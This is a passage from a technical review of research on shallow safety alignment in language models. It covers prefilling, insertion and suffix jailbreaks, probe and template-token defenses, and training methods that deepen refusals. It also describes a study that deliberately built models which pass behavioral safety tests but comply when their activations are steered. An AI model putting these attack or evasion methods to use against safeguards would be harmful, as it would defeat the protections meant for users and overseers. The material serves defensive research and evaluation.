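In October 2025, *Any-Depth Alignment* by Zhang and colleagues tested whether harm remains recognisable hundreds or thousands of tokens into an answer, well past the point where prefilling had defeated most aligned models. They compared the activations at the token the model had just written with those at the template's closing tokens, which they inserted again in the middle of the answer.

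They trained a linear probe for each position on about 600,000 activations. The probes at the re-inserted template tokens separated harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy in every model family tested. Probes on the last written token were consistently less accurate. As the answer grew longer, the signal became clearer at the template tokens and more blurred at the last written token. Inserting an ordinary newline instead of a template token worked much less well, so the interruption alone does not explain the result.

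#### Restoring refusals

Zhang and colleagues built two defenses on this. The first, which needs no training, pauses the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, re-inserts the template tokens on a separate copy of the conversation, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer. The second skips the extra writing and stops the answer if the linear probe detects harm.

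The table shows attack success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, averaged over four automated attacks, one that optimizes a suffix and three that rewrite the prompt.

| Model | No defense | Template tokens re-inserted | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
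| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

Re-inserting the tokens gives the model another chance to refuse, but how much this helps depends on the model. Ministral still answered harmfully 60% of the time. Yet the probe caught nearly every attack on Ministral too, so the model contained information about harm that it mostly did not act on. Zhao and colleagues had found the same separation at an earlier point, before the answer begins.

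The probe's success doesn't show that Ministral uses this information. The first defense is better evidence of what the models can do with their own signals, because there the model itself has to produce the refusal. Zhao and colleagues' account suggests that template tokens work when a newline does not because a model normally turns recognized harm into a refusal at those tokens. In one example with Gemma 2, features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer, then rose sharply when the template tokens appeared.

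The second defense did even better against prefilled answers. With 500 harmful tokens prefilled, re-inserting the template tokens raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate on Qi and colleagues' test set from 1.3% to 79.2%, and the probe flagged 99.7%. The probe might partly have learned the style of a jailbroken GPT model, which wrote both the harmful answers in the probe's training data and the answers used for prefilling. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the probe's failure rates were also low for the attacks in the table, where each model wrote its own answers.

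The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, fell to between 0% and 15% as the prefilled text grew longer. Anthropic's interface doesn't give outsiders access to the model's activations, so Zhang and colleagues could not use the probe. They instead approximated the first defense by adding another, nearly empty assistant turn after the harmful text. This restored the refusal rate to over 95% on AdvBench, even with 500 prefilled tokens, and kept it at 90% or more on all four test sets with up to 2,500 tokens.

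The model had the request and the harmful text in its context throughout, but it was now at the start of a turn, where it has learned to refuse. The result therefore supports both accounts of shallow safety. The ability to refuse is tied to the opening of an answer, as the first-token account says, and the basis for refusing remains later on.

The checks raised few false alarms even though they were frequent. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of Gemma-2-9B's answers. Re-inserting the template tokens led to refusals 6.2% of the time, and the undefended model refused 14.0% of the questions. Neither defense protects a model that people can download, because whoever runs it can leave out the checks.

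#### Fine-tuning again

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B, without updating the probe they had trained beforehand. After 1,000 steps on the harmless Alpaca instructions, the probe still caught over 99% of answers with 100 harmful tokens prefilled. After training on harmful data, it caught about 90% on Gemma and nearly all on Llama. The researchers kept the changes from fine-tuning in a separate small set of weights, called an adapter, which they could switch off during the check. The probe caught prefilled answers almost equally well with the adapter on or off, so fine-tuning had left the signal nearly unchanged. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues had found using a different method earlier in the conversation, at the end of the instruction.

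The agreement has at least one exception. On Gemma, one of the automated rewriting attacks got past the probe in 2% of cases before fine-tuning and 42% after 200 steps on Alpaca. Switching off the adapter during the check reduced the latter rate only to 28%. On Llama-2, the rate rose only from 2% to 4%. Harmless training can evidently weaken even this kind of detection for some combinations of model and attack.

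## 2025 and 2026: why training acts mostly on the opening tokens

Models can recognize harm deep into an answer, yet safety training teaches them to refuse mainly at the start. In June 2024, Qi and colleagues explained this informally, arguing that ordinary training gives a model almost no practice at stopping a harmful answer it has begun. Two later papers tried to derive the pattern from the training loss using quite different arguments, the first of which has a serious problem.

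### The argument from gradient concentration

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argued in November 2025 that shallow safety alignment follows from predicting text one token after another. The usual loss for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* has one term per token:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

They define the gradient size at position *t* as the norm of the gradient of that position's term with respect to the weights θ:

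$$\mathrm{GradMag}(t)=\left\|\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right\|_2.$$

They give two reasons why it should shrink as *t* grows. First, a late token depends on a long context, and they argue that the gradient becomes diluted as it passes back through the attention computations. Second, an early token influences every later prediction, so the weights that handle it receive gradient from many terms, while a late token contributes only to its own. On this view, safety training changes the opening strongly and leaves the rest of the answer only partly trained.

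Both reasons conflict with how the loss works. During training, the model reads a whole answer at once and predicts each token from the true tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. The loss term for token 100 takes the first 99 tokens as fixed input, so the model's own errors cannot build up along the answer. DPO and RLHF weight the terms differently, and in RLHF the model writes the text itself, but the gradient for each token is still computed with the preceding tokens held fixed.

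The gradient from each token's loss term also passes back through the same number of layers, regardless of the token's position. In a 32-layer transformer, the gradients for token 1 and token 100 both pass through 32 layers. Older recurrent networks passed a single state from token to token, and their gradients often faded over long texts. Transformers use attention, which connects each token directly to any earlier one.

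Later loss terms do send gradient back through the activations at earlier tokens, because later predictions use those activations. But this asymmetry doesn't have the claimed effect. The gradient trains the model to process early tokens in a way that helps it predict later ones, which is different from changing what it predicts at the start. Every position also uses the same weights, so there are no separate weights for early positions that could accumulate the extra gradient.

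Pretraining uses the same loss, and base models usually predict the hundredth token of a passage better than the first because they have more context. This suggests that the loss itself does not leave later positions undertrained.

So gradients may well concentrate at the opening, as Qi and colleagues measured during a fine-tuning attack, but path length does not explain this well. Bach and colleagues' evidence is about output probabilities, not GradMag by position. The version in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), keeps the claim that gradient concentration creates "signal decay across token positions".

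### Base-favored tokens

To find where safety training was incomplete, Bach and colleagues counted base-favored tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. They compared ordinary instructions with harmful requests followed by prefilled compliant openings. The harmful requests had about 45 such tokens at the first three positions and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 for ordinary instructions. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

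They read these counts as a sign of incomplete learning, but a token is base-favored precisely when training has lowered its probability. If the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 after a harmful request and the aligned model gives it 0.1, "Sure" is base-favored because training worked. Probabilities sum to one, so any two models that differ will have some base-favored tokens. The comparison also paired the Llama-3.1 base model with the Llama-3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

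Their intervention is more informative than the count. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote an answer, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the two models' scores. This exaggerated whatever alignment had changed. The success rate of attacks that prefilled four tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most ability scores moved by less than two points. The aligned model must therefore have kept some tendency to refuse after a compliant opening, though it was often too weak to produce a refusal without the intervention. This agrees with the earlier finding that prefilling Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded only about half the time.

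Running two models at once takes a lot of compute, so Bach and colleagues also trained the effect into the weights. The first part of their loss makes the model imitate a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which again exaggerates alignment. The second part penalizes the squared scores of the 100 most base-favored tokens on 330 harmful requests and answers. This is slightly odd, because it pushes scores toward zero, and a score of zero does not mean a low probability. They tested the models on 384 AdvBench requests. For the second column, they first fine-tuned each model on the harmless Dolly instructions.

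| Model | Prefilling succeeds, before and after the fix | Harmfulness after Dolly fine-tuning, before and after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% → 0.5% | 21.4% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% → 14.8% | 25.3% → 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% → 44.3% | 24.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% → 16.4% | 10.7% → 4.7% |

These are large improvements, and the last three models are newer than those in most earlier tests. But they don't support the path-length argument, because strengthening refusal at later positions should help regardless of why it was weak there. On Llama-2, the only model on which Bach and colleagues also tried the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, the two methods were nearly equal. Prefilling succeeded 0.8% of the time with recovery examples and 0.5% with the new loss, and both scored 4.4% after fine-tuning. Recovery examples use the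 ordinary sequential loss, which, according to the path-length argument, should not have been able to reach later tokens.

### Autoregressive consistency

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, from June 2026, attributes training's concentration on the opening tokens to the training text. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already finish it, so it has little left to learn from the later words.

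The researchers call this tendency autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of answers if, for any small ε, there is a position *t*_c after which the model is nearly certain of every next token:

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\qquad\text{for all }t>t_c.$$

Any finite answer trivially satisfies this condition if *t*_c lies beyond its end, so the condition only matters when *t*_c comes early. The paper's main assumption is that the condition holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers used in safety training.

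An invented example shows the effect, with "I cannot help with that" as the training answer. At each position there are only two possible tokens, the correct one and a competitor. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is that token's probability minus 1. The last column shows the correct token's probability after one gradient descent step, with step size 1, on both scores.

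| Token to learn | Text before it | Probability | Loss | Gradient on its score | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | the harmful request | 0.02 | 3.91 | −0.98 | 0.13 |
| "that" | the request and "I cannot help with" | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

The gradient on the scores is 98 times as large at the opening token as at the last one. The last token's gradient is tiny because the words before it nearly determine it. Its distance from the start has no direct effect, so a surprising word in the same place would have a large gradient.

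#### The two propositions

Proposition 2.1 is about how far late probabilities can move. It assumes autoregressive consistency and also that the model's token scores change by at most a constant *C* per unit change in the weights. For the base model it then follows that

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\right\|_F< C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\qquad\text{for all }t>t_c.$$

A small change to the weights hardly affects the probabilities at late positions. The proof splits the effect into two steps, from weights to scores and from scores to probabilities, and the gradient vanishes in the second step. If there are only two possible tokens, a change in the correct token's score changes its probability at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99.

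Proposition 2.2 applies this to the losses of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For a refusal of at most *T* tokens, the late positions together contribute at most

$$(T-t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the gradient of the supervised loss, and the researchers conclude that the positions up to *t*_c dominate. In DPO the same reasoning covers the preferred refusal and the rejected harmful answer. A theorem then extends the result to many training steps, as long as the steps are small.

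The bound is too loose to prove the conclusion. With ε = 0.01, it allows 100 late tokens to contribute about 14*C* in total, while a single opening token can contribute at most about 1.4*C*. For supervised fine-tuning, computing the gradient directly gives at most 0.014*C* per late token, or 1.4*C* for all 100, so the conclusion is still reasonable when ε is very small.

To test whether ε is small in real models, the researchers measured the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each next token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability rose sharply after the first positions and settled at around 0.5. The researchers call this a "soft" version of their assumption and note that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do. But at ε = 0.5 the bound in Proposition 2.1 is *C*, which no model could exceed anyway. The average of 0.5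 may combine nearly certain tokens with open choices, in which case the argument would work only for the nearly certain tokens.

The theorem limits the total movement of the weights, which keeps late probabilities close to the base model's, but it assumes without proof that the early probabilities move far enough to produce refusals. If the constant *C* also holds at the early positions, the same limit keeps the early probabilities from moving that far. With ε = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1 for late changes, no token's probability could change by more than about 0.16 anywhere in the answer. The theorem therefore describes the start of training better than its end.

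#### The same refusals in different contexts

Small gradients on late refusal tokens explain why training barely changes the end of a refusal, but they do not fully explain why prefilling works. Even large gradients on those tokens would have taught the model only to finish refusals, and a prefilled answer puts the model in a context that no plain refusal contains. A full explanation also needs the reason Qi and colleagues gave in 2024, that training data lacks such contexts.

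An experiment in the June 2026 paper separates the two fairly well. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on the same 256 harmful requests, always toward the same refusals, and changed only the text before each refusal. They then tested prefilling and insertion, a more general class of attack in which the harmful text can appear anywhere in an answer, even after the model has begun to refuse. The columns show the success rate by length of harmful text.

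| Text before the refusal in training | Prefilling, 25 tokens | Prefilling, 100 tokens | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| The request and a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| The request and a refusal that turns harmful | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

More of the usual safety training did not fix the problem (first row). The second row used the same refusals but placed them after a harmful opening, where the model had given them low probability, and prefilling mostly stopped working. For the third row, the researchers tried 32 positions for each example and trained on the one where the model most favored continuing the harmful text. Insertion then succeeded less than 6% of the time. Results on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were similar, except that on Gemma the third kind of training protected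 less well against prefilling than the second.

In the first row, insertion and prefilling succeed at almost the same rate, so a model that had already begun to refuse was about as easy to get to comply as one that had not. This is evidence against the view that shallow safety alignment protects a fixed number of opening positions, since the most recent text seems to determine what comes next wherever it occurs.

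The success rates are probably too high, because the researchers searched only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. This alone is unlikely to explain the large differences between rows.

### Training that reaches later tokens

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) is a good test of whether the sequential loss makes shallow alignment inevitable. If it did, no training with that loss could go deeper without special data. The paper's method, Staged-Competence, uses the same DPO loss and preference pairs as an ordinary DPO run. It changes both the order of the examples and the reference model, which is the fixed copy that DPO pushes the trained model to stay close to.

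Before training, the researchers had the model answer each prompt and counted a pair of examples as easy if the answer was closer to the safe one than to the unsafe one. They split the pairs into three stages from easy to hard, gradually added harder pairs within each stage, and replaced the reference model with the current model after each stage. They started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose refusals had been removed, so nearly all the safe behavior had to come from the new training.

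To measure depth, they took 200 unsafe answers and computed how far training had lowered the probability of each token:

$$\delta(t)=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Between positions 20 and 100, the average is 3.3 with standard DPO, meaning a typical token has become about 27 times less probable, and 9.0 with Staged-Competence, meaning about 8,100 times less probable. The success rate of prefilling also fell, from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi.

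Even the figure for standard DPO is hard to reconcile with the claim that DPO leaves late positions close to where they began. The rejected answers probably explain the discrepancy. The gradient on a refusal token's logit shrinks toward zero as training raises the token's probability, but the gradient on a harmful token's logit grows as training lowers its probability, from 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 to 0.1 at 0.9 and 0.5 at 0.5. Suppression of a harmful answer therefore starts slowly and speeds up, and a theorem that holds only when the total update is small covers only the slow part.

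But a model that assigns a lower probability to one harmful text has not necessarily learned to refuse, because it can continue with different harmful words. That may be why prefilling attacks still succeeded 34% to 60% of the time against models trained with standard DPO. The 200 test answers also came from the same collection as the training data, so the suppression may be weaker on other harmful text.

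Replacing the reference model may explain part of the extra depth. DPO multiplies the gradient of each pair by σ(−β*k*), where *k* is how much further the model has separated the two answers than its reference has. With the paper's β of 0.1 and a separation of 50, the factor is about 0.007, so the pair barely changes the model. With a new reference, *k* returns to zero and the factor to 0.5. The researchers saw the separation jump at each change of stage. However, they reported depth measurements only for the full method and standard DPO, so it is unknown how much each part contributes to depth. A version with gradually harder pairs and a fixed reference also reduced prefilling success on all three models.

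### Moving the decision instead

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still lets a few tokens settle the answer but tries to control which ones. The trained model writes a line about what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if its final decision is correct for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless and a reply follows, so no judge has to read the reply.

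Over five multi-turn test sets, the average share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. But refusals of harmless questions on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

Autoregressive consistency would predict that training acts mainly around the decision, because the reply mostly follows from it. In the per-token comparison, the divergence between the original and trained models peaks near the position of the decision token and then fades, which fits this prediction. But the researchers computed the divergence on answers written by the original model, which contain no assessment or decision. They took the position of the decision from the trained model's own answers, so the peak shows where in an answer the models differ, not how they handle the decision itself.

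Interventions on the decision are better evidence. When the researchers wrote "refuse" into that line, even the model without the new training gave a safe reply every time. When they wrote "comply", that model's safety collapsed, while the trained models stayed far safer. Training had therefore changed more than the choice of label. The researchers then left the refusal decision in place and prefilled harmful text after it. Without the new training, a handful of prefilled tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama lost its protection gradually. On Qwen, training had moved the decision to a better place, but the reply after it was still nearly as shallow as before.

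### Which account the analysis supports

The argument from the loss starts from a formula, so it is neither behavioral nor internal evidence in the usual sense, though the measurements offered in support are mostly next-token probabilities, which are behavioral. It assumes little about the network beyond the constant *C*, and almost any network would satisfy that assumption. It does not address which layers change, whether refusal uses one direction or several, or why the weight changes in the small models of Jain and colleagues lay mostly outside the original outputs.

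The 2025 and 2026 arguments support the behavioral account because they supply a cause for the pattern that Qi and colleagues found in outputs. The 2026 argument gives more of this support, but it still relies on the informal point from 2024 about missing contexts. Changing those contexts changed the failure, which is stronger support than either derivation.

The internal findings are compatible with this explanation but do not follow from it. If the loss mostly trains a model to decide whether to open with a refusal, a small change in its processing near the end of the prompt could be enough, and researchers did find refusal signals there. The June 2026 researchers describe their work as complementary to studies of refusal directions. To establish a direct link, researchers would need to follow one model through safety training and record, at each step, the gradient at each token position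 and the growth of its refusal direction. Neither derivation includes this measurement.

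## 2026: both kinds of evidence on the same models

Most of the studies so far relied mainly on one kind of evidence and used the other as a check. Three papers from 2026 compare the two on the same models, so we can ask whether researchers learned anything from the internal measurements that they did not learn from the outputs.

### Models built to pass safety tests

A model that refuses every request a tester tries may still be one small change away from answering them. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (June 2026), Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues call this problem the audit gap, the difference between the safety that ordinary tests certify and the vulnerability that only an intervention on the model reveals. They built models with such a gap to show that it can exist.

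They fine-tuned a copy of each of three small aligned models released in 2024 on harmful answers. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original model's average activation on harmful requests from the harmful copy's to get a direction from safe to harmful. They then trained another copy, which they call the dissociated model, to refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply whenever they added the harmful direction to its activations, scaled to 6% of the activations' usual size. In normal use, a KL penalty kept its next-token probabilities close to the original's at every position. The training also pulled the model's activations at the end of a harmful request toward those of the harmful copy.

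The table compares each original model with its dissociated version. The tests in the first three rows only observe the model, and those in the last three intervene on it.

| Test (original / dissociated) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests answered | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Requests in simple jailbreak wording answered | 7% / 0% | 0% / 33% | 20% / 27% |
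| Probe: score gap between harmful answers and refusals | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.989 / 0.988 |
| Answered after adding the harmful direction | 0% / 96% | 8% / 83% | 17% / 88% |
| Answered after an optimized push of the same size | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning until 80% answered | 10.0 / 5.0 | 16.7 / 5.0 | 25.0 / 5.0 |

The result for the harmful direction is expected, since the researchers trained the models to respond to it. The optimized push is better evidence because the search for it did not use that direction. Random pushes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time. The fine-tuning result also held on harmful data from a source not used to build the models, although the lead was smaller on Gemma, at 13.3 steps against 20.0.

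Jiang and colleagues also turned the size of the weakness into a number, the Latent Vulnerability Score:

$$\mathrm{LVS}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;S(y)-S(y')\big)}{\log(1+\|\delta\|)+10^{-4}}.$$

Here *S* is a harmlessness score from a reward model, *y* is the normal answer, and *y′* is the answer after a push δ to the activations. The overall score rises when a small push makes an answer much more harmful. At the middle layer, the dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as their originals. An openly harmful model scores near zero because its normal answers are already harmful, so a low score is little evidence of robust safety unless the model also refuses harmful requests in normal use.

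#### What the ordinary tests missed

The probe, an internal measurement, also missed the weakness. It was poorly suited to finding it, because Jiang and colleagues had trained it to tell refusals from compliant answers using the activations of the answer itself, where the text already shows whether the model refused. Activations at the last token of the request were more informative. On a scale where the original model is 0 and the harmful copy is 1, the dissociated models were at 0.98 or 0.99 in the middle layer, even for requests they went on to refuse, but only 0.10 to 0.41 at the output layer. An auditor could not easily repeat this measurement, because the scale requires a harmful copy of the model.

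The behavioral tests were weak as well. The jailbreak test had only 15 prompts, deliberately worded simply, and on Llama the dissociated model answered five of them while the original answered none. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to sampling variation, partly because the difference was reversed on Gemma. They then ran an automated suffix attack on the Llama pair, which succeeded on 13 of 25 requests with the dissociated model and 4 of 25 with the original. The median successful search took 21 steps on the dissociated model and 166 on the original.

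The suffix attack is a behavioral test, and it distinguished between the two Llama models. So part of the audit gap comes from differences in how strong the tests are, regardless of whether they examine outputs.

#### Two objections

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these models are artificial. They call them an existence proof and do not claim that ordinary training produces anything similar. They also ran a version of the audit on four released aligned models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 60 harmful requests. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a weakness specific to one direction. It answered 16 requests when they pushed it away from refusing along its own refusal direction, and 8 when they pushed it in a random direction. A version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, the 2024 defense that disrupts harmful activations, answered none under any intervention.

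This survey is reassuring only about interventions of that size. Llama 3 withstood them, but in 2024 Zou, Phan and colleagues had broken the safeguards of the ordinary Llama-3-8B with a stronger intervention, and Schwinn had done the same to the version with circuit breakers. An audit by intervention has the same limitation that Jiang and colleagues find in behavioral tests, because it covers only what the auditor tried.

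The other objection is that vulnerability to intervention matters only where someone can intervene. Nobody outside a company can add a vector to the activations of a model that runs on its servers. Anyone can do so with a downloaded model, but they can also fine-tune it. The original models' safety training failed within 25 steps of fine-tuning, so needing only 5 makes very little difference to an attacker.

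The case for using the audit as an early warning is stronger if models that fail easily under internal interventions are also easier to jailbreak with prompts. The suffix attack suggests they are, but it is one test on one pair of models. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that prompts alone are enough to exploit the weakness.

### Three ways of training a refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, looked for hidden differences that nobody had put there on purpose. In September 2026 they reported on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each of which they had trained to refuse in three ways:

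- Supervised fine-tuning used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added an explanation, before each safety decision, of why the request was safe or harmful.
- ORPO, a preference method like DPO but without a separate reference model, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The comparison is fairly well controlled, though ORPO needs pairs of answers and so used a different set of 11,179 prompts. For each model, the table gives the attack success rate on 420 requests from the StrongREJECT set, most of them under some form of attack, and the share of harmless XSTest questions the model refused.

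| Training (attack success / harmless refused) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Reasoning-augmented | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

The outputs alone show differences between the methods. Supervised fine-tuning gave the worst result on both measures for every model, except that the base models had higher attack rates. Reasoning worked very well on Gemma, which refused almost no harmless questions.

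#### How concentrated the refusal is

To find the parts that produce a refusal, the researchers ran each model on a harmful request but replaced the activation of one part with its value from a harmless request. They then measured how much this shifted the model's preference between a refusing and a compliant opening. A score of 1 means that the replacement makes the model respond as it would to the harmless request. A negative score means that the replacement strengthens the refusal, so the part had been weakening it.

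In Llama, one attention head near the output had the dominant effect after supervised fine-tuning, at −0.33. With reasoning, one late MLP block scored 0.90, close to controlling the refusal by itself, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread the effect evenly, with every tested part scoring between 0.24 and 0.47, and reasoning again produced a less even pattern. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under every method.

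Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's results don't show that concentrated refusals are easier to attack. They treat concentration as a weakness, which is plausible because a refusal that depends on one part of the model should be easy to remove. But Gemma's refusals were about equally spread out after supervised fine-tuning and after ORPO, yet attacks succeeded 31.0% of the time on one version and never on the other. Llama's most concentrated refusal came from reasoning, which cut attack success to a fifth of the rate after supervised fine-tuning. Concentration may matter more when someone deletes weights or trains the model further, but the study tested neither.

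#### Could outputs have shown the difference?

The researchers conclude that the internal structures predict vulnerabilities "that standard behavioral evaluation cannot detect", but their evidence for those vulnerabilities is behavioral. They measured the attack success rate separately for each class of attack, using 60 requests per class. Llama with supervised fine-tuning answered 65% of role-play requests and 56.7% of requests that asked for an agreeable opening. Qwen resisted both but was weaker against encoded requests, and even after ORPO it answered 18.3% of those in one encoding. These differences are lost in a single average, but a table by attack class shows them without any look inside the model.

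The proposed link between structure and vulnerability is also doubtful. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem argue that Llama and Gemma are vulnerable to role play and similar attacks because refusal is concentrated in attention heads. But they had found that refusal was evenly spread in Gemma, which was about as vulnerable as Llama, with attack success rates of roughly 50% to 60%. Qwen already answered over 70% of encoded requests as a base model, so structures formed in later training cannot fully explain its weakness to them.

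In all three models, the refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning resembled the one after ORPO more than either resembled the direction after reasoning. The attack success rates don't reflect this similarity, since supervised fine-tuning and ORPO lie furthest apart on StrongREJECT. The models do differ internally, but this difference evidently doesn't determine how safe they are.

The other result is that, in Gemma with reasoning, adding the refusal direction worked better at the layers where it was largest than at the layers with the largest causal effect. The first intervention lowered the success rate of a separate set of jailbreaks from 36.0% to 17.2%, and the second lowered it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Neither reduced the model's accuracy on test questions much. A similar intervention on Llama lowered its accuracy after supervised fine-tuning from 35.5% to zero. A developer can't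 tell from outputs which layer to adjust. These results come from single runs, though, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched between refusal and compliance across two identical runs of one Gemma model.

### Where reasoning models lose the refusal

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so their output has two openings, the start of the reasoning and the start of the answer. Researchers have reported a loss of refusal at both.

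In *First Token Matters* (September 2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues traced the loss to the start of the reasoning. They studied three models of 7 to 14 billion weights, which DeepSeek had made by training Llama and Qwen models on the reasoning of its larger R1. They compared each with an ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family. They extracted a refusal direction for each layer of the ordinary model, then confirmed that these directions also worked in the reasoning model. In the 8-billion-weight model, adding the directions lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 21%, and subtracting them raised it to 75%.

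They then measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along these directions at every token. While the models read a harmful request, the signal was fairly similar in both. At the first generated token it stayed high in the ordinary model and dropped sharply in the reasoning model. The gap between the two models widened by 189% of the average signal size for the 8-billion-weight pair, 100% for the 14-billion pair and only 20% for the 7-billion pair.

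Forcing the reasoning to begin with the single word "Safety" lowered the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-weight model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-weight one. Longer phrases were not reliably better. Adding the refusal directions at the first token worked about as well as forcing the word "Safety".

#### A drop on harmless questions too

Yang, Yu and colleagues report in an appendix that the 8-billion-weight model, which had the largest drop on harmful requests, also had a noticeable drop at the same token on harmless ones, while the 7-billion-weight model did not. A drop that also occurs on harmless requests is harder to interpret, because it cannot by itself show that the model is set to comply with a harmful one.

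The drop may partly have a more ordinary explanation, which is that the reasoning models are starting to reason. They nearly always begin with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refuse, while the ordinary models often begin a refusal with "I'm sorry". So at the first generated token the two models have usually read different words, which may explain some of the gap between them.

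The experiments with the first word show that the opening affects what follows, but not that the drop in the signal causes the failure, because a reminder about safety would probably help whether or not the signal had dropped. The longest phrase tested came from SafePath, a 2025 method that had already used it to start the reasoning.

The internal finding suggested where to put a defense. The researchers trained one artificial token, a vector with no corresponding word, and inserted it where the reasoning begins. Attack success on StrongREJECT fell to 2.2% on the 8-billion-weight model and 4.8% on the 7-billion-weight one. The same kind of token at the start of the user's request did not help, with attack success at 41.9% and 64.9%. The defense also made the models refuse more harmless questions, with refusals rising from 5.2% to 11.6% on the larger model and from 13.2% to 37.2% on the smaller.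 Suffix attacks still succeeded a quarter of the time on the larger model. Yang, Yu and colleagues suggest that some jailbreaks act earlier, by stopping the model from recognizing harm, and that a fix at the first token comes too late for those.

#### The other end of the reasoning

In October 2025, Yin, Leong and colleagues had found the loss in a different place, as reported in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and tracked its score through the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose and leveled off at about the same height as in well-aligned ones, then fell abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. These template tokens close the reasoning and resemble the closing tokens that Leong, Yin and colleagues had linked to refusals in ordinary models.

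Both studies included the same 7- and 8-billion-weight DeepSeek models, but they used different measurements and their results disagree. Yin and colleagues applied a classifier to the last layer, while Yang, Yu and colleagues averaged over all layers and used directions taken from another model. A signal that dips at the first token, recovers during the reasoning and falls again at the end would fit both results.

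The evidence that the later drop matters is somewhat better. Yin and colleagues traced it to a small group of attention heads, and disabling about 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. They also fine-tuned on only the training examples with the largest drops, less than 2% of the usual safety data, and this improved safety about as much as training on all of it. The internal measurement identified examples that a judge reading the answers would have found hard to pick out, because two equally harmful answers can come from very different drops.

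The well-aligned reasoning models in the study, including Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, showed little or no drop. Reasoning therefore does not always make a model lose the refusal, and the loss may mostly affect models that received little safety training after they were taught to reason.

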